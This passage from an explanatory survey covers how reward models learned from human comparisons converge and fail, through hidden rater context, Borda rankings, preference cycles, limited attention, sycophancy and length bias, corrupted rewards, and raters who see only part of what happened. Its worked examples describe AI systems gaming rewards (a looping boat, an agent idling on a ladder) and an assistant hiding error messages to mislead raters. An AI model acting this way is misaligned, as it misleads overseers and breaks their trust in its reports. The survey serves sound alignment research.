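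How quickly the scores converge depends partly on which replies are compared with each other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, allow any pattern of comparisons and win rates close to 0 or 1. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for a pair of items partly by their effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance there would be between them if a resistor joined each compared pair. It is low when many short chains of comparisons connect the two items. If ten replies are arranged in a line and raters compare only neighbours, the resistance between the two ends is nine times that between neighbours. The bound also contains a term for how well connected the whole set is.

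Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, challenge the use of such results for neural networks. Some replies are so similar that every network in a given class scores them almost equally. Suppose raters always prefer one of two such replies, and no network in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.001. A network that scores both replies zero has a loss of 0.6931, close to the best achievable loss of 0.6926, even though it hasn't learned which reply is better. Mohri and Zhong prove that without a minimum required gap between scores, called a margin, a low loss cannot guarantee a low ranking error for every possible dataset. Their proof uses a dataset containing only one such pair, so it doesn't show that ordinary training misranks replies that differ clearly. Because a fixed margin would also force the model to score near-synonyms differently, they propose a margin that grows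 with the difference in meaning.

### Raters who want different things

Preference data usually pool the choices of many people, and the reward model's input doesn't identify who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for any information that affects the label but is missing from the model's input. They proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a reply beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that produces the same ranking.

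If every pair is equally common, the delta rule's corrections to a reply's score balance when its total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores must have the same order as the actual win rates. The proof lets each reply have its own score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite without changing the order.

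This ranking can be far from a ranking by average benefit. In an example with two replies, 60 per cent of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 10. Each rater picks the reply they value more.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 0 | 10 |
| Mean value | 0.6 | 4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 40% |

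The reward model scores A 0.41 higher than B, although B's mean value is more than six times as high. Least-squares training on numerical ratings would converge to the mean values, 0.6 for A and 4 for B. More comparisons cannot correct the order, because the labels don't record that the minority values B at 10. If the minority valued B at only 1, B's mean value would be 0.4 and A should rank first, but the comparison data would be the same. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of mean values from comparisons with hidden context.

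The result depends on how raters choose. If each rater's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the majority would pick A only 73 per cent of the time, because their rewards for A and B differ by only 1, and the minority would almost never pick A. A would then win 44 per cent of comparisons, so B would rank first. But the fitted difference in reward would be 0.25, while the true mean difference is 3.4.

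Mean value may also be the wrong target, because it assumes that one person's 10 is comparable with another's 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda count and the mean value rank replies in the same order if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every reply.

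With three or more replies, the ranking can also depend on which alternatives the raters saw. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but converges to the same kind of limit. In the paper's example, each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and two equally common types of user value three replies as follows.

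| | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Reply 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Reply 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If reply 3 makes up 2 per cent of the sampled replies and the others are equally common, reply 2 ranks first. If reply 3 makes up 4 per cent, reply 1 ranks first, because reply 1 beats reply 3 in 57 per cent of comparisons and reply 2 beats it in only 52 per cent. This reversal occurs without any change in users' values, and it persists with unlimited data.

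Borda counts can also rank a reply first when nobody likes it much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three groups of readers: one strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest mean value, but the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons and ranks first. A policy trained to maximise the score could exploit even this small margin.

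Raters who understand the rule have a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who likes A best and considers B its main rival can help A by voting against B in every comparison, even when the other reply is clearly worse.

### Remedies and their limits

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model predicts a range of values for each reply instead of one score. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies in which raters were instructed to choose the more helpful reply for half the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward model did not receive the instruction, so it was hidden context. The researchers counted how often each model preferred the harmful reply in pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful answers.

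| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value that a reply has a predicted 1 per cent chance of falling below. Using it halved the standard model's failures but slightly reduced accuracy. Predicting a distribution did not help when replies were judged by the ordinary score. The model also attributed a smaller share of the variation in value to the replies themselves for the mixed data than for either half, which could alert a developer to hidden context. But the cautious score penalises any reply that raters disagree about, including one that is harmless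 and valuable to a minority.

Other remedies collect information about the raters. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward across types of user as the target. Comparisons determine each type's reward only up to an added constant. Changing these constants can change the result of a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off type", but not the order in which the average ranks the options. Comparisons without any information about the raters cannot identify this average, but a second label from the same rater alongside each comparison is enough for an approximate correction. For data in which every type labels every pair, the researchers found a loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right one. This loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they proved that no such loss can use the others. Training a separate reward model for each type uses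 all the pairs but takes more compute and storage.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise choices alone can be insufficient to separate groups with different preferences. They propose richer feedback and methods that infer each rater's group during training. For example, a ranking of three replies shows how one person's choices are related, which separate anonymous comparisons do not.

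In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) argue that when raters must choose, an even split has at least three possible explanations, and that additional questions can distinguish them.

| Explanation of a 50–50 split | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with the earlier answer | Raters abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
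| Two equal camps have fixed views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If raters disagree because of random errors, a developer needs more labels. If they fall into fixed camps, the developer may need personalised models, and if they have no preference, a clearer question may help. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices identify only the overall balance of preference. A developer also has to repeat questions to measure lasting disagreement between raters, and allow abstentions to measure missing preferences.

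Their proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once the rater's views are fixed. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it would violate this assumption and look like a member of a fixed camp. They tested the method only on synthetic data that matched its assumptions. If raters always choose the reply they value more, neither repetition nor abstention can show that the minority in the two-reply example values B at 10.

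### Preferences that fit no single score

Disagreement can also produce a set of preferences that no scores reproduce. The Bradley-Terry model requires log-odds to add along a chain. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, then A must beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time. Xing (2026) states the general test in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. When raters have compared enough pairs to connect all the replies, scores fit the preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

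The clearest violation is an *intransitive cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A group of raters can produce one even if each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of them rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each reply then beats the next by two to one, so the log-odds around the loop are 0.69 each and sum to 2.08. A single person can also have cyclic preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons.

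Training still converges. If the comparisons connect all the replies and no preference is unanimous, the loss has a single minimum once the developer fixes the arbitrary constant in the scores. For the cycle, with all pairs equally common, the three replies have equal scores at the minimum, so the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. If the dataset leaves out the comparison of C with A, the scores fit the other two pairs exactly, but the model predicts that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, when C beats A 67 per cent of the time.

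Near indifference, the limit has a simple description. Let ρᵢⱼ be the share of comparisons between replies i and j, and ℓᵢⱼ the log-odds that raters prefer i. The corrections to reply i's score balance when its actual and predicted wins agree. Close to zero, the logistic function of t is approximately ½ + t/4, so the condition becomes

Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ(ℓᵢⱼ − (sᵢ − sⱼ)) = 0

for every reply i. These are the equations of weighted least squares. The scores converge approximately to the projection of the log-odds onto the differences that scores can express, just as a linear predictor converges to the projection of numerical rewards onto its features. Farther from indifference, the limit minimises the weighted KL divergence instead.

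The projection discards the part of the log-odds that circulates around loops. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) describes a method that separates this part from the consensus ranking and divides it into inconsistencies within triangles and around larger loops. A developer can use the size of these inconsistencies to judge how much a single score leaves out.

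### Limited attention

Xing argues that such inconsistencies arise whenever some differences are easier to notice than others, even if all raters share the same values. In the model, the log-odds for a pair are

default + attention × true difference in reward

The default covers influences such as presentation order or a preference for familiar formats. The attention multiplier is high when the difference is easy to spot and low when finding it takes effort. A 50–50 split may therefore mean that two replies are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw raters missed. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

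If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the scores are a rescaled version of the true rewards. A consistent preference for some format also fits the model exactly, but the fitted scores include that preference as if it were part of the reward. If attention varies between pairs, the log-odds generally fail the loop test.

Xing's main example has three replies with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. There are no defaults, and the majority is right about every pair. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small number. The difference between B and C is thus much easier to see than the others. With equally common pairs and C's score set to 0, the projection equations for A and B are

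2s_A − s_B = 2ε

2s_B − s_A = 4ε

so s_A = 8ε/3 and s_B = 10ε/3. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is better and most raters say so when they compare the two. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds sum to 5ε. The fit removes a third of this from each pair, which turns A's lead of ε over B into a deficit of 2ε/3.

The reversal also occurs well away from indifference. These are the exact limits for ε = 0.4.

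| Pair | Raters who prefer the better reply | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

This is again the Borda ranking, which puts B above A because B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons on average and A wins 60 per cent. B's average is higher because it beats C so often. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

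| Pairs in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 2.67ε | 3.33ε | 0 |
| A with B, and A with C | ε | 0 | 0 |
| A with B, and B with C | 6ε | 5ε | 0 |
| A with C, and B with C | ε | 5ε | 0 |

Near indifference, A regains first place when the comparison of A with B is more than twice as common as each of the others.

Other ways of summarising the comparisons can give different winners. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) describe one, *rank centrality*, in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. It ranks options by how much time a hypothetical rater would spend on each while repeatedly switching between them according to the preference probabilities. With the example's probabilities, it puts A first. They treat the choice of summary as a decision for the developer to make explicitly, since no ranking method is best by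 every standard.

Xing also argues that a better estimator cannot solve the underlying problem. If the defaults for each pair can take any value, any set of rewards can explain any set of preference probabilities, so the data cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. This is correct, but it depends on leaving the defaults unrestricted. Without defaults, every set of rewards that explains the example puts A above B and B above C. The sizes of the differences remain unknown, but counting majorities recovers the order that the Bradley-Terry fit reverses.

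Low attention also makes labels less informative. Suppose one of two replies is better by 1 point, and a developer wants to identify it with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Xing's lower bound on the number of labels needed is 4 if the attention multiplier is 1, but 325 if it is 0.1. The information in each label is roughly proportional to the square of the attention multiplier, so it can be cheaper to help raters examine a pair properly than to collect more labels.

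Xing looked for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops accounted for 4.2 per cent of the weighted squared log-odds. In simulations where a single score per model was correct, sampling noise alone produced 2.5 per cent on average and rarely produced a share as large as the observed one (p = 0.008). No single set of scores therefore explains the votes, but the misfit is small, at about 0.0013 bits per comparison after a correction for noise. The evidence weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

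The votes pooled many people and prompts, which can create preference loops (A over B, B over C, C over A) even when every voter pays attention. They also ranked whole language models, so they are weak evidence about competing replies to one prompt, where a hidden flaw may matter more.

Xing's other dataset, from an earlier experiment, measures differences in perception directly. The 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer it was. The time taken to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. The average time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

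Xing therefore recommends that developers record response times along with labels. The times could help distinguish a near-tie from an obvious difference that a rater misjudged. But the experiment did not include large differences that were hard to see, and a rater who overlooks a flaw may take as long as one who compares two equally good replies.

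## When the feedback measures something other than the intended reward

A learner can converge with all the inputs it needs and plenty of data and still be wrong because its feedback does not measure the intended reward. Random mistakes in the feedback do not change the limit of a linear delta rule. If the mistakes vary systematically with the input, the learner learns to predict them as part of the reward.

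### Noise and systematic error

Write the training signal as r = u + e, where u is the intended reward and e is the error in the feedback. The least-squares equations become

E[xxᵀ]w = E[xu] + E[xe]

If the errors average zero for every input, the last term is zero and the weights have the same limit as with perfect feedback, although individual runs vary more.

If the feedback for input x has an average error of b(x), the predictions converge to the projection of the intended reward plus the projection of b. For example, suppose a correct answer should earn 1 and a wrong answer 0, but raters add 0.3 to any long answer. With inputs for correctness, length and a constant background, the weights converge to 1 for correctness, 0.3 for length and 0 for the background. If the raters instead added 0.3 to every answer, the background weight would converge to 0.3, the length weight would converge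 to 0, and the ranking would stay correct.

Leaving out the length input shifts the bias to whichever inputs correlate with length. For example, if 80 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones are long, the weight on correctness rises to 1.12 and the background weight to 0.12.

Comparisons are more sensitive to noise, because the logistic curve is not linear. If raters press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, a true preference of 90 per cent appears as 82 per cent, and the difference in scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.52. But the majority's choice in each pair stays the same.

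### Biases in real preference data

Favoring replies that agree with the user is a well-studied systematic error. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three datasets of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the claims in the user's message and whether those claims were valid. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

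| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user is right, so it isn't an error in itself. But a reward model that cannot distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn to reward agreement in general. The preference also varies between datasets: Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries to represent diverse values, slightly penalised it. The grader matched the majority human label on 92 per cent of 299 test items, so the smallest differences in the table deserve little weight.

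The Chatbot Arena figure may be due to voters judging replies to their own messages. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) predicts that if people tend to reward agreement with themselves, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the replies. It also notes that a dataset containing both sides of every debate can still teach a reward model to favour agreement, because raters on each side may prefer replies that endorse their own view.

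Reward models show a bias towards agreeing with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a model that had favoured the correct answer stopped favouring it when the user suggested a different one. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the rate ranged from 22 to 55 per cent across five reward models. Removing the direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement usually lowered the rate, but on school mathematics questions it raised one model's rate from 76 to 89 per cent.

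Length and style have similar effects. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible. The tested models preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time and the version with lists or similar structure 89.5 per cent of the time. Across five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

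The reward models' training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two replies was structured, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a score difference of 0.64, but a model that adds 0.64 to every structured reply will choose the structured one every time the replies are otherwise equal. People mostly agreed with the models' choices on structure, but disagreed with them on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

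Using language models instead of people as raters introduces other biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model using automated judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Emphasising these values, which were selected because they seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement, raised its rate by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

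### When the errors could be anything

A designer needs to know something about the form of a bias to correct it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that no agent can reliably do well without this knowledge. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. They give the example of a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, earning a high observed reward while losing every race.

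Any such world has a mirror world in which each true reward u becomes 1 − u and a different corruption function produces exactly the same observations. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so behaviour that does well in one does badly in the other. Every agent's worst-case *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

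The theorem allows any corruption function, which is much more pessimistic than most real situations. But limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem by itself. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases with n risky states, at most two of them corrupt, in which an agent that tries to infer the true reward still loses an average of 1 − 1/n per step. The agent learns about each state's reward only while in that state, so no observation from another state can show that a high reward observed in a corrupt state is false.

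The solution is to get feedback about a state from outside that state. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which corrupts its reports. The first reports a reward of 0 for itself, and the second reports 1 for itself. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If each state instead reports on both, and both report 0 for the first and 1 for the second, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

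If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state it can observe from a known safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, most of the reports are guaranteed to be correct. Everitt and colleagues suggest that stories about human values or occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor could supply such feedback.

The majority argument works better for broken sensors than for human biases. When three raters judge each reply, a majority vote gives the right answer if at most one is unreliable, but if all three prefer long replies, the vote repeats their shared mistake. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that systematic human errors probably need different assumptions.

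### Comparisons based on regret

People sometimes give accurate feedback about a quantity other than the one the designer assumes. Reward models for robots and games often learn from comparisons of short segments of behaviour, and the standard method assumes that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens if people instead prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible behaviour.

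Suppose a robot has to reach a door and loses 1 point for every step. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the door, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the standard assumption predicts that people will choose each equally often. But the second segment adds four steps to the robot's journey, two going the wrong way and two to return. Its regret is 4 and the first segment's is 0, so most people would probably prefer the first.

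The regret of a single action is the expected return from acting optimally, minus the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Its negative is the *optimal advantage*, written A*. In the example, A* is 0 for a step towards the door, −1 for standing still and −2 for a step away, while the true reward is −1 in every case. If people compare segments by regret, a reward model that assumes they compare total rewards will fit A* instead of the reward.

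Mistaking the optimal advantage function, A*, for the reward can be harmless. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage, so a policy earns the maximum total of 0 only if it always takes one of the best actions. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, for any discount factor. A* can also make training easier, because it penalises each suboptimal action immediately. In simulations, an agent learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

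Comparisons between segments of equal length again determine the scores only up to an added constant, c. In tasks that can vary in length, adding c to the score of every step changes the total by an amount that depends on the number of steps. With c = 1.5, the robot earns 0.5 for every step it stands still, so it can collect more by waiting than by reaching the door. With c = −0.1, a robot that should patrol forever loses 0.1 per step even when it patrols perfectly, so it will eventually score higher by switching itself off.

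In practice, errors in the learned advantage can have the same effect. Knox and colleagues looked for loops, sequences of actions that return the agent to the state where it started. If the learned advantages around some loop add up to a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever and never finish, but if every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to finish even when it should continue. They compared this policy with one that chooses the action with the highest learned advantage at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of those.

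Designers can reduce the problem by including segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. This brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Choosing the action with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem entirely, because adding a constant does not change which action is best.

Training for language models usually treats a whole reply as a single action and ignores what happens later in the conversation. It therefore favours the reply with the highest score, whether that score represents reward or advantage. Knox and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the method works despite its questionable assumption about how people choose. Their experiments used preferences simulated with the regret model, so they show what happens when people choose by regret, but not how often people do so.

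### Means scored as ends

People may also prefer a state because of what it leads to. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. A reward predictor trained on that choice may learn to value eating vegetables for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that this error can be much more harmful than learning the advantage.

Suppose people compare two steps from the same state and judge each by the reward in the starting state plus the optimal value of the next state, V*. The starting reward is the same for both steps, so it cancels, and the log-odds of the choice equal the difference between the two next states' values. A reward model that assigns a score to each state will therefore converge to V* plus a constant if chains of comparisons connect all the states.

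The paper's example has three states. In the common state, an agent that tries to move has a small chance of reaching the instrumental goal and otherwise stays where it is. From the instrumental goal it can either stay or move to the terminal goal, which always returns it to the common state. Take a chance of 1/15 and true rewards of 0, −1 and 20. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 15 steps in the common state for every one in each of the others. Its average reward is

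(15 × 0 − 1 + 20)/17 = 19/17 ≈ 1.12

which is the best any policy can achieve. With no discounting, V* measures how much more total reward the agent can expect from a given state than from 1.12 per step. An attempt to leave the common state earns nothing, and so falls 1.12 short of the average. To make up for this, a 1/15 chance of reaching the instrumental goal must be worth 1.12, so the instrumental goal's value is 15 × 1.12 ≈ 16.8 above the common state's. The terminal goal's value is 20 − 1.12 ≈ 18.9 above it.

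| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The learned reward ranks the states in order of usefulness, but an agent that maximises it makes the worst possible choice.

| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always try to move | 2.1 | 1.12 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
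| Go to the instrumental goal and stay | 16.8 | −1 |

The instrumental goal is valuable only because it leads to the terminal goal, but the agent receives learned reward for every step it spends at the instrumental goal. If it moves on to the terminal goal, it receives slightly more reward for one step, then spends about 15 steps in the common state, where it receives less.

Partly confusing the true reward with V* is enough to cause this. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the two, staying at the instrumental goal becomes the best policy once the weight on V* exceeds about 13 per cent. The paper proves that this threshold becomes arbitrarily small as the terminal reward grows and the chance of leaving the common state shrinks.

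The advantage would give the right answer in the same example. Staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −2.12, because the agent loses 1 point and misses out on the average of 1.12. Unlike V*, which rewards the agent for being in a good position, the advantage rewards it only for using that position well.

The same answers can lead to either result. If outcomes are deterministic and both segments start in the same state, judging by regret gives the same choices as judging by reward plus future value. A model that scores states then learns V*, while a model that scores actions learns the correct differences between actions in each state. Recovering the advantage up to a single constant also requires comparisons between segments that start in different states.

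The paper describes a similar failure in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a learned reward for the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed towards a key and then stayed on the top rung of a ladder. Reaching the top was a useful step that the agent could repeat indefinitely, while finishing the level ended the game. The paper's examples from other settings are mainly hypothetical, such as an AI therapist that keeps a patient doing short exercises instead of progressing to a cure. Also, the learned function can be equated exactly with V* only when the comparisons are between single steps. With longer segments, it becomes a mixture of reward and value.

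### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who know exactly what they want may still not know what the AI did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that a rater sees a limited record of each episode, forms beliefs about what happened, and compares episodes by their expected returns under those beliefs. If a given episode always produces the same record, standard training converges to the return the rater expects based on that record, plus a constant.

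One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 1, no attempt 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. A hidden failure leaves the same empty log as no attempt. If the rater thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability p, the learned return for an empty log is −2p. At p = 0.1, a hidden failure scores −0.2 and a visible one −1, so the learned reward favours hiding errors, as it does for any p below 0.5.

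Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant looks better by making the rater overestimate its work. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the assistant accepts a lower true return to keep the rater from underestimating its work. For instance, a successful installation may normally print no message, but if the rater is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal under the learned return but not under the true one must show at least one of these problems when compared with a truly optimal policy that is suboptimal under the learned return.

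A designer who knows the rater's beliefs can do better, by attributing each judgement to what the rater thinks happened. Let G be the true return of every possible episode and let B be the matrix of the rater's beliefs, with one row for each record and one column for each episode. The comparisons then determine BG up to a constant, but many different returns can give the same BG. The designer can recover G only up to a constant and any element of

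ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B contains every change in the returns that averages zero under each of the rater's beliefs. The set im Γ contains the returns that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of these two sets the *ambiguity*.

In the installation example, a success looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had turned error messages off. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely. A return of 1 in both cases then produces the same feedback as a return of 11 for success with messages off and −9 for success with messages on, because each pair averages 1. Even a designer who knows the rater's beliefs perfectly could therefore infer a reward that encourages the assistant to turn messages off.

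The example with the long log has no ambiguity, so the feedback determines the return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of the two examples with a simulated rater. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four. They attribute one of these successes, where some ambiguity remained, to luck.

### Making the rater's beliefs complete

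Nobody forms beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a complex environment, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs using a smaller number of features that matter to the rater (*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, 2025). They assume that the rater's score is a weighted sum of the features the rater thinks are present, which leaves the familiar problem of finding weights from examples.

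The table adapts their example of a person who evaluates code. Each entry shows how much of a feature the rater believes a piece of code contains.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D contains a security vulnerability that the rater missed. With only A to D, the first column is all zeros, so we can't tell from the scores how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, and a reward that favours them would fit equally well. Adding E, where the rater notices the vulnerability, determines the missing weight even though the rater is still wrong about D.

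Suppose that validity is worth 1 and a vulnerability is worth −10. The rater gives D a score of 1 and E a score of −9, so the designer can recover the −10 from the difference. But if the designer assumes that the rater saw the vulnerability in both, a least-squares fit to the five scores gives the vulnerability a weight of −5, half the true penalty.

The general condition is *completeness*. A model of the rater's beliefs is complete if any two sets of feature weights that fit the feedback also give every possible output the same true return. Lang and Forré prove that a model is complete if the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the feature lists in the rater's beliefs. This requirement is also necessary if the designer knows nothing else about the weights. Prior knowledge can replace some examples. For instance, three suitable examples can determine four weights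 if the designer already knows that two of them are equal and opposite.

Completeness allows the rater to be wrong about some things, but it requires the designer to know what the rater believes. In the code example, the designer has to know that the rater missed D's vulnerability. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of large AI models to approximate people's concepts and beliefs, but they have not yet tested this.

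Lang and colleagues proved that if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the belief matrix, which models the rater's beliefs, cause only small errors in the inferred return. The bound on those errors weakens as the beliefs come closer to leaving some ambiguity. But in *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that in tasks with continuous actions, tiny errors in a model of how people act can cause almost unlimited errors in the inferred reward.

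### Learning from examples with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues collect examples of behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, and train a network to predict the reward directly from the behaviour, so they don't have to specify how people behave. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where it should put an object, but never picked the object up. The network had learned what these gestures meant from other tasks, and inferred a reward for the new one.

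Training minimises squared error, so with enough data the network's prediction converges to the average true reward among tasks that produce the same behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that a policy trained on this prediction achieves the best expected return possible with the available information. The prediction equals the intended reward only if the behaviour identifies that reward. If two goals lead to identical behaviour, the network predicts a weighted average of their rewards.

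The proof assumes that the network can represent the correct answer, that training finds the best fit, and that the states with known rewards cover everything the policy might encounter. It also assumes that the relationship between behaviour and reward stays the same after training.

In the gesture test, the resulting policy scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 means ending as far from the goal as it started and 1 means reaching the goal. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the demonstrations scored 0 or less. In another test, the arm in the demonstrations circled the wrong position. The table shows how the scores depended on the amount of training data.

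| Training tasks | Known rewards per task | Reaching a target | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

These rewards came from a simulator, which can generate millions of them with little effort. For language models, developers would have to use questions with known answers or replies with deliberate flaws. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a limited version of this by adding comparisons in which the reply with the exaggerated feature always lost. This reduced disagreement with human judges only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

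Developers most need help with tasks that people cannot check, but known answers are hardest to obtain for those tasks. Suppose that 80 per cent of the answers raters approve on the training questions are correct. A network trained to predict correctness from approval alone will learn to predict 0.8 for an approved answer. If raters are easier to fool on harder questions, and only half of the answers they approve there are correct, the network will still predict 0.8. To learn the correct value of 0.5, it needs some hard questions with known answers, or another input that indicates when raters are less reliable.

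## When the learner's choices determine what data it sees

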